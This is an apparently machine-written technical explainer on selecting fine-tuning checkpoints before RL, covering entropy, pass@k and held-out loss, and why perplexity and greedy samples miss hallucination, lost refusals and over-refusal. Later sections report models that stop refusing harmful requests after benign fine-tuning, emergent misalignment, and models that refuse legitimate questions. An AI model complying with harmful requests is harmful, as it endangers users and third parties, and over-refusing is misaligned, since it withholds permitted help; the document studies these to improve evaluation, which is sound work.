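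Aphale and Liu also raised entropy artificially with label smoothing, which trains the model to leave a little probability on every token in its vocabulary. In a test with one seed, this increased the last Qwen checkpoint's pass@1 to 60%, but its pass@10 during RL never rose above 21.4%. They attribute this to the method spreading probability over arbitrary tokens, so the extra entropy doesn't correspond to other good solutions.

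Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, found a similar limit with Qwen3-4B. They trained some copies with an ordinary warm-up on a teacher's solutions and others by on-policy distillation, which uses the teacher's feedback on the copies' own replies. Before RL, the two groups had similar accuracy and overlapping entropy. After 260 steps of RL, the distilled copies scored 38.5% to 43.1%, while the others scored 33.4% to 36.8%.

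Some ordinary warm-up checkpoints had higher entropy than distilled ones but still scored lower after RL. Acikgoz and colleagues suggest that feedback on the student's own replies prepared it better for RL, which also uses the student's replies. Among the distilled checkpoints they tested, the most accurate one before RL was also the best afterwards, so accuracy before RL isn't always misleading.

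Entropy values from different studies are also hard to compare. Aphale and Liu measured uncertainty only at the first token of the reply, while other researchers average over many tokens. A developer should measure entropy on the same prompts and at the same token positions for every checkpoint, and compare the checkpoints with one another rather than with a published cutoff.

### Too little warm-up

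Stopping early preserves variety, but the model may not yet have learned the behavior that RL should improve. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows both kinds of failure in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that was learning to run Python code while solving mathematics problems. The researchers started RL from epochs 1, 8 and 16 of the warm-up. Training from epochs 1 and 16 eventually collapsed, while epoch 8 was a usable starting point.

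After one epoch, the model called the tool often but hadn't learned to use it well. It repeated checks, got stuck in loops and ran out of space before answering. RL rewarded only correct final answers, and Cheng and colleagues think it amplified these behaviors.

The epoch-16 checkpoint was more accurate than the epoch-8 one, so its failure was harder to predict. RL systems usually generate replies with one program and update the model with another, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. One difference between the checkpoints was that this mismatch was about five times as large for epoch 16. Cheng and colleagues attribute the larger mismatch to overfitting and recommend choosing a checkpoint by pass@k and reply length rather than training loss.

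The RL settings also affected stability. Training collapsed when the developers made four updates from each batch of replies, and became stable when they generated new replies for every update. A failed run therefore doesn't prove that the warm-up checkpoint was at fault.

Held-out loss can help a developer judge when more warm-up is unlikely to help. Acikgoz and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B between 25 and 348 steps of warm-up before on-policy distillation. Accuracy after distillation was 30.9% with 25 steps and about 35% with 75 to 150 steps, and more warm-up brought little improvement. The validation loss first levelled off near step 100. They noticed afterwards that this matched the accuracy results, and the next stage was distillation rather than RL, so the plateau is a good place to start testing checkpoints but doesn't prove that one is ready.

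Some models gain little from a warm-up even when it greatly improves their starting accuracy. *SignalReasoner* (Sun, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve graduate-level signal processing problems. One warm-up epoch on 3,542 worked solutions raised its accuracy from 12.37% to 28.75%. The table shows the results after RL with GRPO and two related methods, GSPO and GMPO, which differ in how they limit the size of each update.

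| RL method | Without warm-up | With warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.50% | 34.38% |
| GSPO | 34.88% | 37.75% |
| GMPO | 34.63% | 39.12% |

The 16-point advantage before RL disappeared with GRPO, but some of it remained with the other methods. The test set had 800 questions, so each result has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the differences between methods are less certain than they look. They are still a reason for developers to test checkpoints with the RL method they intend to use.

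### A good fit doesn't have to prevent learning

A model that has learned its demonstrations very well can still gain a lot from RL if the demonstrations leave something useful to discover. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* with invented biographies, so that the model couldn't know the facts from pretraining.

The final task required the model to combine facts it had memorised with facts in the prompt. For example, the prompt might name a company's new editor, and the model had to recall the editor's business partner and that partner's occupation. One version of Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on the two skills separately, and another was trained on the combined task. The table gives their accuracy on the combined task before RL.

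| Warm-up | Familiar combinations | New combinations of familiar relations | Relations absent from the training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate skills | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| Combined task | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |

The model trained on separate skills improved greatly when RL moved on to the combined task. The model trained directly on that task gained almost nothing, and did worse on unfamiliar relations even after RL. Both models had enough demonstrations to learn what they practised, so a close fit to the training data didn't by itself prevent improvement. The gain from RL depended on whether the model had useful skills that it hadn't yet learned to combine.

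The experiment shows why low accuracy on the final task is a poor reason to reject a checkpoint. If some of the checkpoint's randomly sampled replies already combine the skills correctly, RL can make those replies more common. The experiment compared different demonstrations, not different numbers of epochs, so it doesn't show that an overtrained checkpoint can recover.

### Why loss can be a poor guide to replies and a good guide to RL

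Earlier experiments, including those on InstructGPT and LIMA, found that replies often kept improving after held-out loss began to rise. The RL experiments measured something different, so their results don't necessarily conflict with this. Longer training can improve the model's usual reply while removing the less common replies that RL needs.

Suppose the demonstrators use method A 80% of the time and method B 20% of the time on a type of problem, regardless of which problem they are given. Method A gives the right answer to nine problems in ten, and only method B solves the tenth. An early checkpoint copies these proportions, while a later one uses A 98% of the time and B 2%.

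| | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss on the choice of method (nats) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Greedy accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Pass@1 | 74% | 88% |
| Chance of solving the tenth problem in eight samples | 83% | 15% |

The later checkpoint gives users better replies when they are randomly sampled, and greedy decoding shows no difference between the two checkpoints. But the early checkpoint uses method B often enough for RL to reinforce it where it works. The later one rarely uses B, so most groups of samples for the tenth problem contain only wrong answers. Held-out loss rises because the later checkpoint gives B too little probability, which also limits RL.

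Loss shouldn't be the only criterion, because a checkpoint can have a low loss by imitating the style of the demonstrations without solving enough problems for RL to learn from. The procedure in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* first removes any checkpoint that has both a higher loss and a lower accuracy than another, so a less accurate checkpoint can stay if its loss is also lower. It then ranks the rest by pass@k.

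Loss can rise only because the model has stopped using an alternative wording that makes no difference to the answer. Hyperfitted models can have a very high loss and still write varied text in response to different prompts. Pass@k helps because it measures whether the remaining variety includes correct solutions.

### Does this apply to chat trained on preferences?

These findings come almost entirely from mathematics, code and other tasks with checkable answers. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* tests only mathematics with GRPO, so a developer can't use its correlations to judge how well loss or pass@k will predict the results of training a general chat model on human preferences.

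The need for variety probably carries over to both the comparisons that train the reward model and RL. RL can't easily reinforce a better kind of reply if the model almost never writes it.

But a reward model's scores are usually decimals, so two replies rarely get exactly the same one. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so three replies that score 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 get the same advantages as three that score 1, 2 and 3. If the model has lost its variety, training may therefore respond strongly to tiny differences that are mostly errors in the reward model. Counting groups with identical scores would not detect this problem.

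Pass@k also requires a definition of success, which chat tasks often lack. One substitute is the expected score of the best of k replies. Suppose four replies to a prompt score 1, 2, 3 and 6. Their average is 3, but the average of the better score in each of the six possible pairs, which is the k = 2 case, is 4.33. If all four replies scored 3, both averages would be 3, and there would be no better reply to reinforce.

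The reward model's mistakes also affect this measure, so a checkpoint could look promising because one reply in 16 scored well for its length or confident wording. People should read the highest-scoring replies before the developer treats them as evidence of RL potential. Ordinary pass@k still works for chat tasks with checkable requirements, such as following a word limit or producing valid code.

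### Choosing among four checkpoints

The following example uses invented figures. A team has saved four checkpoints from one warm-up on mathematics and plans to run GRPO. It measured each checkpoint's held-out loss on the same dialogues, then tested each checkpoint on 500 problems that are similar to the ones it will use for RL but not among them. The team estimated pass@16 from 64 random samples per problem and averaged entropy over the tokens of those samples.

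| Checkpoint | Epochs | Held-out loss | Greedy accuracy | Entropy (nats) | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.62 | 31% | 0.45 | 52% |
| B | 2 | 0.55 | 40% | 0.30 | 71% |
| C | 4 | 0.60 | 43% | 0.19 | 69% |
| D | 10 | 0.94 | 44% | 0.05 | 57% |

The team can reject A first. It has the highest entropy, but its varied answers are mostly wrong. B is more accurate, has a lower loss and solves many more problems within 16 attempts.

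D has the best greedy accuracy, but it is only one point above C's. Its pass@16 is 14 points below B's, and its low entropy and high loss suggest that it has lost other ways to solve the problems, so it would be the riskiest starting point for RL.

B and C are close, with a two-point difference in pass@16 and a standard error of about 1.4 points if they differ on 10% of the problems. C is more accurate with greedy decoding, but B is better on loss and entropy. Since the number of epochs varied and RL comes next, B is the better default.

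If the team can run a further test, it could sample groups of answers to the actual RL prompts from each checkpoint and compare how many groups contain both correct and wrong answers. It could also start a short RL run from each checkpoint. A short run can reveal a collapse but is less useful for ranking two healthy checkpoints, because the one that improves faster at first may not finish higher.

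These measurements take much more compute than a few greedy samples but much less than full RL. With 64 replies to each of 500 problems and 600 tokens per reply, each checkpoint generates 19.2 million tokens. At 2,000 tokens a second, this takes about 2 hours and 40 minutes per checkpoint, or less than 11 hours for all four. Using 16 replies per problem instead of 64 would cut the total to under three hours but make the estimate of pass@16 less precise.

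If the team planned to release the model without RL, it would have less reason to choose B, because C gives better greedy answers. D's one-point advantage over C is too small to justify its loss of variety.

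## What neither check shows about helpfulness and harmlessness

A checkpoint can have low perplexity and fluent greedy samples and still give users false information or help with dangerous requests. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the demonstrators' replies, and most tokens in those replies have little to do with whether a reply is true or safe. Someone reading a few dozen greedy samples will often miss a well-written mistake, and a fault that affects one reply in fifty may not appear in the samples at all.

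### Errors in replies that look helpful

A wrong dose or a missing "not" barely changes the average loss over a long medical answer. A checkpoint that writes "This medicine is safe with alcohol" instead of "This medicine is not safe with alcohol" can still have lower perplexity than one that gets the warning right, if it predicts the rest of the reply slightly better.

A greedy sample would contain the false sentence, but the reader would have to know the medicine to catch it. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) includes replies to the same requests from several versions of LLaMA, an early open model from Meta. When a user asked how to get to the Gershwin Theatre in New York, three versions gave different addresses, at 222 West 45th, 47th and 51st Street. At most one can be right, but all three replies read like ordinary directions. A developer who read only one version's replies would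 see a single address and have no obvious reason to doubt it.

Another user asked what Thomas Edison invented. One version replied only "The light bulb." A second wrote a long paragraph that wrongly credited him with inventing the video camera. Yang and colleagues present the long reply as better because it is more comprehensive, and many readers would probably agree on a first reading.

A model can lower its loss by copying mistakes in the demonstrations. Suppose a demonstrator wrote that the capital of Australia is Sydney. A checkpoint that gives "Sydney" a probability of 80% has a loss of 0.22 nats on that word. A checkpoint that gives "Canberra" 95% and "Sydney" 4% has a loss of 3.22 nats, so the checkpoint with the wrong answer scores better. The same applies to demonstrations that are vague or padded.

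### Similar perplexity, different quality

Yang and colleagues also compared perplexity with judgments of quality, but they used GPT-3 to compute the perplexity of the trained models' replies, rather than measuring the trained models' perplexity on held-out text.

Developers tested two ways of training LLaMA-7B without human labels, context distillation and RLCD. In context distillation, a model writes replies with an added instruction, such as to be harmless, and the developers fine-tune LLaMA-7B on those replies with the instruction removed. This is a supervised warm-up on model-written demonstrations. RLCD also collects replies written under the opposite instruction. The developers train a reward model to prefer the replies written under the original instruction, then use it for RL.

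People compared 200 pairs of replies on an eight-point scale, on which the two methods' average scores add up to 9. GPT-4 chose the better reply in each of 1,000 pairs. A separate reward model, trained on human preferences, also scored the replies. The first column of the table gives the type of prompt and the size of the model that wrote the training data. The other columns give the figure for context distillation first.

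| Prompts | Perplexity under GPT-3 | Human score | GPT-4 preference | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, 7B | 2.24 / 2.23 | 4.49 / 4.51 | 30.3% / 69.7% | 0.80 / 1.43 |
| Harmlessness, 30B | 2.05 / 2.34 | 4.20 / 4.80 | 35.5% / 64.5% | 1.07 / 1.28 |
| Helpfulness, 7B | 2.16 / 2.24 | 3.27 / 5.73 | 10.5% / 89.5% | −0.19 / 0.98 |
| Helpfulness, 30B | 2.00 / 2.15 | 3.28 / 5.72 | 25.1% / 74.9% | −0.28 / 0.80 |

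In the first row, RLCD and context distillation have almost the same perplexity, although RLCD did clearly better in the GPT-4 and reward-model evaluations. Yang and colleagues conclude that context distillation performed poorly in their main evaluations. But the human raters scored the two methods almost equally for harmlessness, so this row is weak evidence on its own.

The helpfulness rows are more convincing because RLCD did much better in ratings by people, GPT-4 and the reward model, even though its replies had slightly higher perplexity. This may be because short, generic replies are easy to predict. These are old, small models, but the example shows that text can have low perplexity under another language model whether or not it helps the user.

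### Why lost refusals barely change the loss

Dangerous requests make up a small part of most dialogue sets, so a model can stop refusing them with almost no effect on the average loss. Suppose 10 of 1,000 held-out dialogues call for a refusal, and every reply has 100 tokens. A later checkpoint stops refusing, and each of the ten refusals becomes 20 nats less likely, which means its probability falls by a factor of about 485 million. The increase in the average loss is

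(10 × 20) / (1,000 × 100) = 0.002 nats per token

If the perplexity was 4.000, it is now 4.008. A change this small could easily come from training with a different random seed, and a slight improvement on the other 990 replies would cancel it.

Twenty nats may also be too high. If the probability of refusing falls from 99% to 10%, but the refusals are worded the same way, the log-probability of each refusal falls by only 2.3 nats. The perplexity then rises from 4.000 to 4.001, even though the model now complies with nine dangerous requests in ten.

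Teacher forcing helps explain why the increase can be so small. During the measurement, the model sees the demonstrator's first words, and the rest of a refusal is easy to predict once it has begun. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a model that no longer refuses can keep much of its ability to refuse. Starting such a model's replies with a fixed refusal phrase reduced the rate of unsafe answers by 50% without further training.

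A developer can make the loss more sensitive to changes in refusals by reporting it separately for them. In the first example, the loss on the ten refusals rises by 0.2 nats per token, which increases their perplexity by 22%. If each refusal's 20-nat increase falls entirely on its first five tokens, the loss on those tokens rises by 4 nats per token. Using 200 held-out refusals would give a steadier figure than ten and take seconds to score.

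Loss on the demonstrators' refusals still measures wording, so a checkpoint that refuses more briefly than they did could have a high loss and be just as safe. Perplexity is also a poor guide to whether refusals will last through later fine-tuning. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compared the perplexity of the replies used for safety training with how well models kept their safe behaviour, and found a correlation of only 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation.

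### How little a clean set of replies proves

Greedy samples can reveal a lost refusal directly, but only if the prompts include enough dangerous requests. If a model gives harmful replies to a share p of such requests, the chance of seeing none in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

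| Prompts with no harmful reply | 10 | 50 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest plausible rate (95% bound) | 26% | 5.8% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 prompts, the bound is close to 3/n. After 50 clean replies, the true rate of harmful replies could still be 5.8%. At that rate, a service that received 100,000 dangerous requests a month would give 5,800 harmful replies a month.

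The calculation assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of the dangerous requests users will make, which is rarely true. Test prompts tend to contain an explicit harmful purpose, while a real user may leave it out or mention it only in passing, so the rate in use could be higher than the bound.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a supervised model on 1,000 examples, 13 of which fully or partly refused a toxic or malicious request. They then tested the model on 30 sensitive prompts, with one random sample for each. It responded safely to 80% of them, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It sometimes refused outright, for example when asked for a celebrity's address, but it was more likely to respond unsafely when the malicious intent was implicit.

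These percentages are rough because there were so few prompts. The 95% interval is about 63% to 90% for the 80%, and about 31% to 83% for the 6 in 10. Zhou and colleagues also examined 50 ordinary replies from the same model, and found that 44 met the prompt's requirements and 25 were excellent. A developer who read only those 50 replies would have little reason to suspect that the model complied with some malicious requests.

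### Refusals vary from draw to draw

A model that complies with a harmful request in 10% of random samples may still refuse it in its greedy sample, because the most probable tokens can form a refusal. Greedy decoding will then never reveal the fault. One random sample has a 10% chance of revealing it, eight have a 57% chance and 20 have an 88% chance.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often a chat model's response to a harmful request changes between refusal and compliance when the random seed and temperature vary. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered all 876 requests 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across its 20 replies.

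The table shows the share of requests whose label changed between the five seeds at a fixed temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

Some of these changes come from the judge. For 9 of the 154 requests to which Qwen2.5 gave five identical replies at temperature 0, the judge gave those replies mixed labels. Many other changes are between a refusal and a partly compliant reply. Across all 20 settings, an average of 24.9% of requests changed label, but this fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal. The models were least consistent on requests for copyrighted text and most consistent on self-harm, so the instability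 may be greatest where the boundary of acceptable behaviour is unclear.

Larsen also estimated how many replies a test needs to sample. For Llama 3.1 8B, one greedy reply matched the most common label of the five greedy replies 98.7% of the time, while one reply at temperature 1 matched the most common label at that temperature 90.3% of the time. The greedy figure shows that greedy tests are repeatable, but not that they predict what users will get at a higher temperature.

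The most common label is also the wrong measure of a rare harm. If a model refuses a harmful request in 18 of 20 draws and complies in the other two, the most common label is a refusal, but about one in ten users who send that request would get a harmful reply. A developer should therefore record the share of harmful draws for each request.

As with other faults, sampling more responses per prompt doesn't make up for testing too few prompts. If the model always complies with 5.8% of dangerous requests, there is a 5% chance that a set of 50 test prompts includes none of them, however many responses the developer samples for each prompt.

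### Harmless demonstrations can weaken refusals

A warm-up that starts from a base model has to teach the model to refuse. If a developer starts from an existing chat model instead, for example to train a specialist, the warm-up can also remove refusals the model already had, even if none of the demonstrations is harmful.

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on just 100 ordinary examples, and the rate of unsafe answers rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%. In a parallel test, the same amount of fine-tuning reduced accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, by only about 10%. Random examples did about as much damage as specially selected ones, so removing a few unusual examples is unlikely to prevent the problem. A small number of safety examples restored the models' refusals of harmful requests.

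In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two larger collections of 14,624 general instructions without safety-related questions, repeating each run with five random seeds. They tested the models after every epoch on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests. In every case, fine-tuning substantially increased the share of requests the model fulfilled, and further epochs either increased it again or left it at the higher level.

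The results varied between seeds. In the most extreme case, Llama fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests after four epochs on the same data. A developer who trained only one model on each of two datasets could therefore mistake variation between seeds for an effect of the data. The increase was much smaller when Fraser and colleagues replaced the human-written answers with answers the Llama model had written itself.

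GPT-4o-mini became less likely to fulfil unsafe requests after fine-tuning through OpenAI's service. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI applies its own safeguards during or after the training, so this result doesn't show that the model itself is less vulnerable.

In emergent misalignment, training a model on one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models and found it consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Where it appeared, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before the misalignment began. A developer who tracked only progress on the task would have seen that progress level off while the model's behaviour on other questions got worse.

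Reckless medical advice had a stronger effect. All 12 models tested became misaligned, on average after making only 38.6% of their progress on the task. Only 5 of 15 affected cases showed both misalignment and untruthfulness, so a test for one can miss the other. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend testing intermediate checkpoints as well as the final one.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment on other questions usually rose as the loss on narrow, harmful data fell. Changing the learning-rate schedule didn't produce a run with clearly better behaviour at a similar or lower loss. If the demonstrations were bad, a developer who chose the checkpoint with the lowest loss would therefore tend to choose one of the worst behaved.

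These results don't predict what a particular warm-up will do. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment is brittle and highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. The experiments also compared safety with task performance or with loss on narrow data, not with loss on general held-out dialogue. The main reason to expect held-out perplexity to miss such a change is that refusals are rare and so contribute little to the average.

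### Refusing too much

As Fraser and colleagues also point out, a model that refused every request would pass any test made up only of harmful requests. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found a milder version of this in the released Claude models it tested, which had low harmfulness scores partly because they refused most often.

The ten harmless requests in the greedy prompt pool can expose only obvious over-refusal. XSTest and OR-Bench, two public sets cited in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025), allow a larger test. The invented results below show why a developer needs both rates.

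| Checkpoint | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses similar harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 38% |
| B | 96% | 5% |
| C | 71% | 1% |

A handles harmful requests best but refuses more than a third of legitimate questions. C rarely refuses legitimate questions but complies with far too many harmful requests. B is the best starting point, though its 4% failure rate may still be too high for some products.

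A reply can be harmless without being a refusal. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) checked 200 Chinese and Hindi replies that a judge had labelled non-harmful, from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Of these, 40.0% were genuine refusals, while 51.5% avoided the request because of its language or were failed text. A model that often fails in these ways may become more dangerous as its command of the language improves, so the labels should distinguish refusals from replies that failed for other reasons.

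Counts of variety can mislead in the opposite direction. Distinct words made up 11.0% of all words in the 7B RLCD model's replies to harmlessness prompts, compared with 20.0% for context distillation. Yang and colleagues attribute this to repeated wording in the RLCD model's refusals, which were often correct. A fall in the number of distinct openings on dangerous requests may therefore be an improvement.

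### What to add, and what it costs

The table gives rough estimates of the resources needed for five further tests. Each test covers one checkpoint, except the preference test, which compares two. The computing times assume that the software generates 2,000 tokens a second and that replies are 300 tokens long, or 100 for short factual questions.

| Test | Example size | Approximate work |
|---|---|---|
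| Blind pairwise preference | 400 comparisons | 13 hours at two minutes each |
| Reward scores | 1,000 replies | A few minutes, once there is a reward model |
| Factual checks | 1,000 short questions, and 50 long replies with ten claims each | One minute of generation, and 17 hours to check the claims at two minutes each |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 600 prompts with 20 draws each | 30 minutes of generation, time for a judge model, and over three hours to check 200 labels by hand |
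| Multi-turn tests | 100 conversations | 17 hours at ten minutes each |

Blind pairwise preference is the most direct test of which checkpoint people find more helpful. It is noisy, but a judge model can make some of the comparisons. When Zhou and colleagues compared annotators on 50 examples, crowd workers agreed with one another 82% of the time and with GPT-4 78%. Their scoring gave half a point when only one of the two annotators called a tie. The test measures relative quality, so the winner may still be bad. Raters can also prefer a long reply containing a false claim, like the one about Edison, unless they have time to look things up.

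Reward scores let developers compare many checkpoints quickly, but a reward model may judge helpfulness much better than harmlessness. Yang and colleagues tested several reward models on 2,000 human-labelled pairs. One trained on a 7B model's own judgments matched the human labels on 60.6% of the helpfulness pairs but only 35.6% of the harmlessness pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The reward model from their method matched 64.4% and 52.4%. Developers should measure this agreement separately for each quality before relying on the scores.

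Factual checks matter even if the demonstrations are accurate. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reports that hallucination increased with any amount of fine-tuning, whether the data was benign or malicious. The developer should therefore ask the model the same factual questions before and after the warm-up, including some about people or books that don't exist, to test whether it admits that it doesn't know. A program can mark short answers, but to measure how often the model adds false details to long explanations, someone has to check each claim.

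Refusal and over-refusal sets need repeated samples at the product's temperature and separate results for each type of harm. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that a low overall rate of misalignment can hide a large shift in one behaviour. It also warns that a judge model's labels are not ground truth, even after several checks, so the table includes time to review some of them by hand.

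Replies marked as compliant can also differ in how much harm they could do. When Fraser and colleagues asked two fine-tuned models for insults to use at a family dinner, the benchmark marked both replies as compliant. One was a harmless remark about the economy, with a toxicity score of 0.04 out of 1, and the other was a list of abuse that scored 0.90. Reading the compliant replies helps separate serious failures from harmless ones. Even then, the set covers only the kinds of harm its makers thought to include.

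Multi-turn tests can reveal faults that single replies don't, such as suggesting a recipe that ignores an allergy the user mentioned five messages earlier. They can also show whether the model takes account of a user's earlier statement that they want to hurt someone. A little training data can change multi-turn performance a lot. Zhou and colleagues found that LIMA could hold a coherent conversation when trained without any dialogue examples, and that adding only 30 improved this dramatically. Scripted user messages are quick to run but can't respond to what the model writes. Human testers can, but they take much longer, and 100 conversations cover few of the paths a real one could take.

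### Why the cheap checks still come first

A team can use perplexity and greedy samples to rule out broken models before running these tests. Suppose the team has four checkpoints and wants people to compare every pair. Six comparisons at 13 hours each take about 80 hours. If greedy samples show that one checkpoint never ends its replies, the team can drop it, which leaves three comparisons and saves about 40 hours of reading.

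Perplexity and greedy samples also make safety results easier to interpret, because a broken model can appear safe. If it can't write a usable answer, it can't give much harmful help, and a judge may label its replies non-harmful. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples of fine-tuned models whose incoherent replies received unreliable safety labels. Larsen found that full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, and suggests that some of the replies may have been too incoherent to help with the request.

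Both checks are also quick enough to run on every checkpoint. Measuring the loss on refusals separately and adding a few dozen pairs of harmful and harmless requests to the samples would take only minutes more, and the developer could run the larger tests wherever either result changed suddenly.
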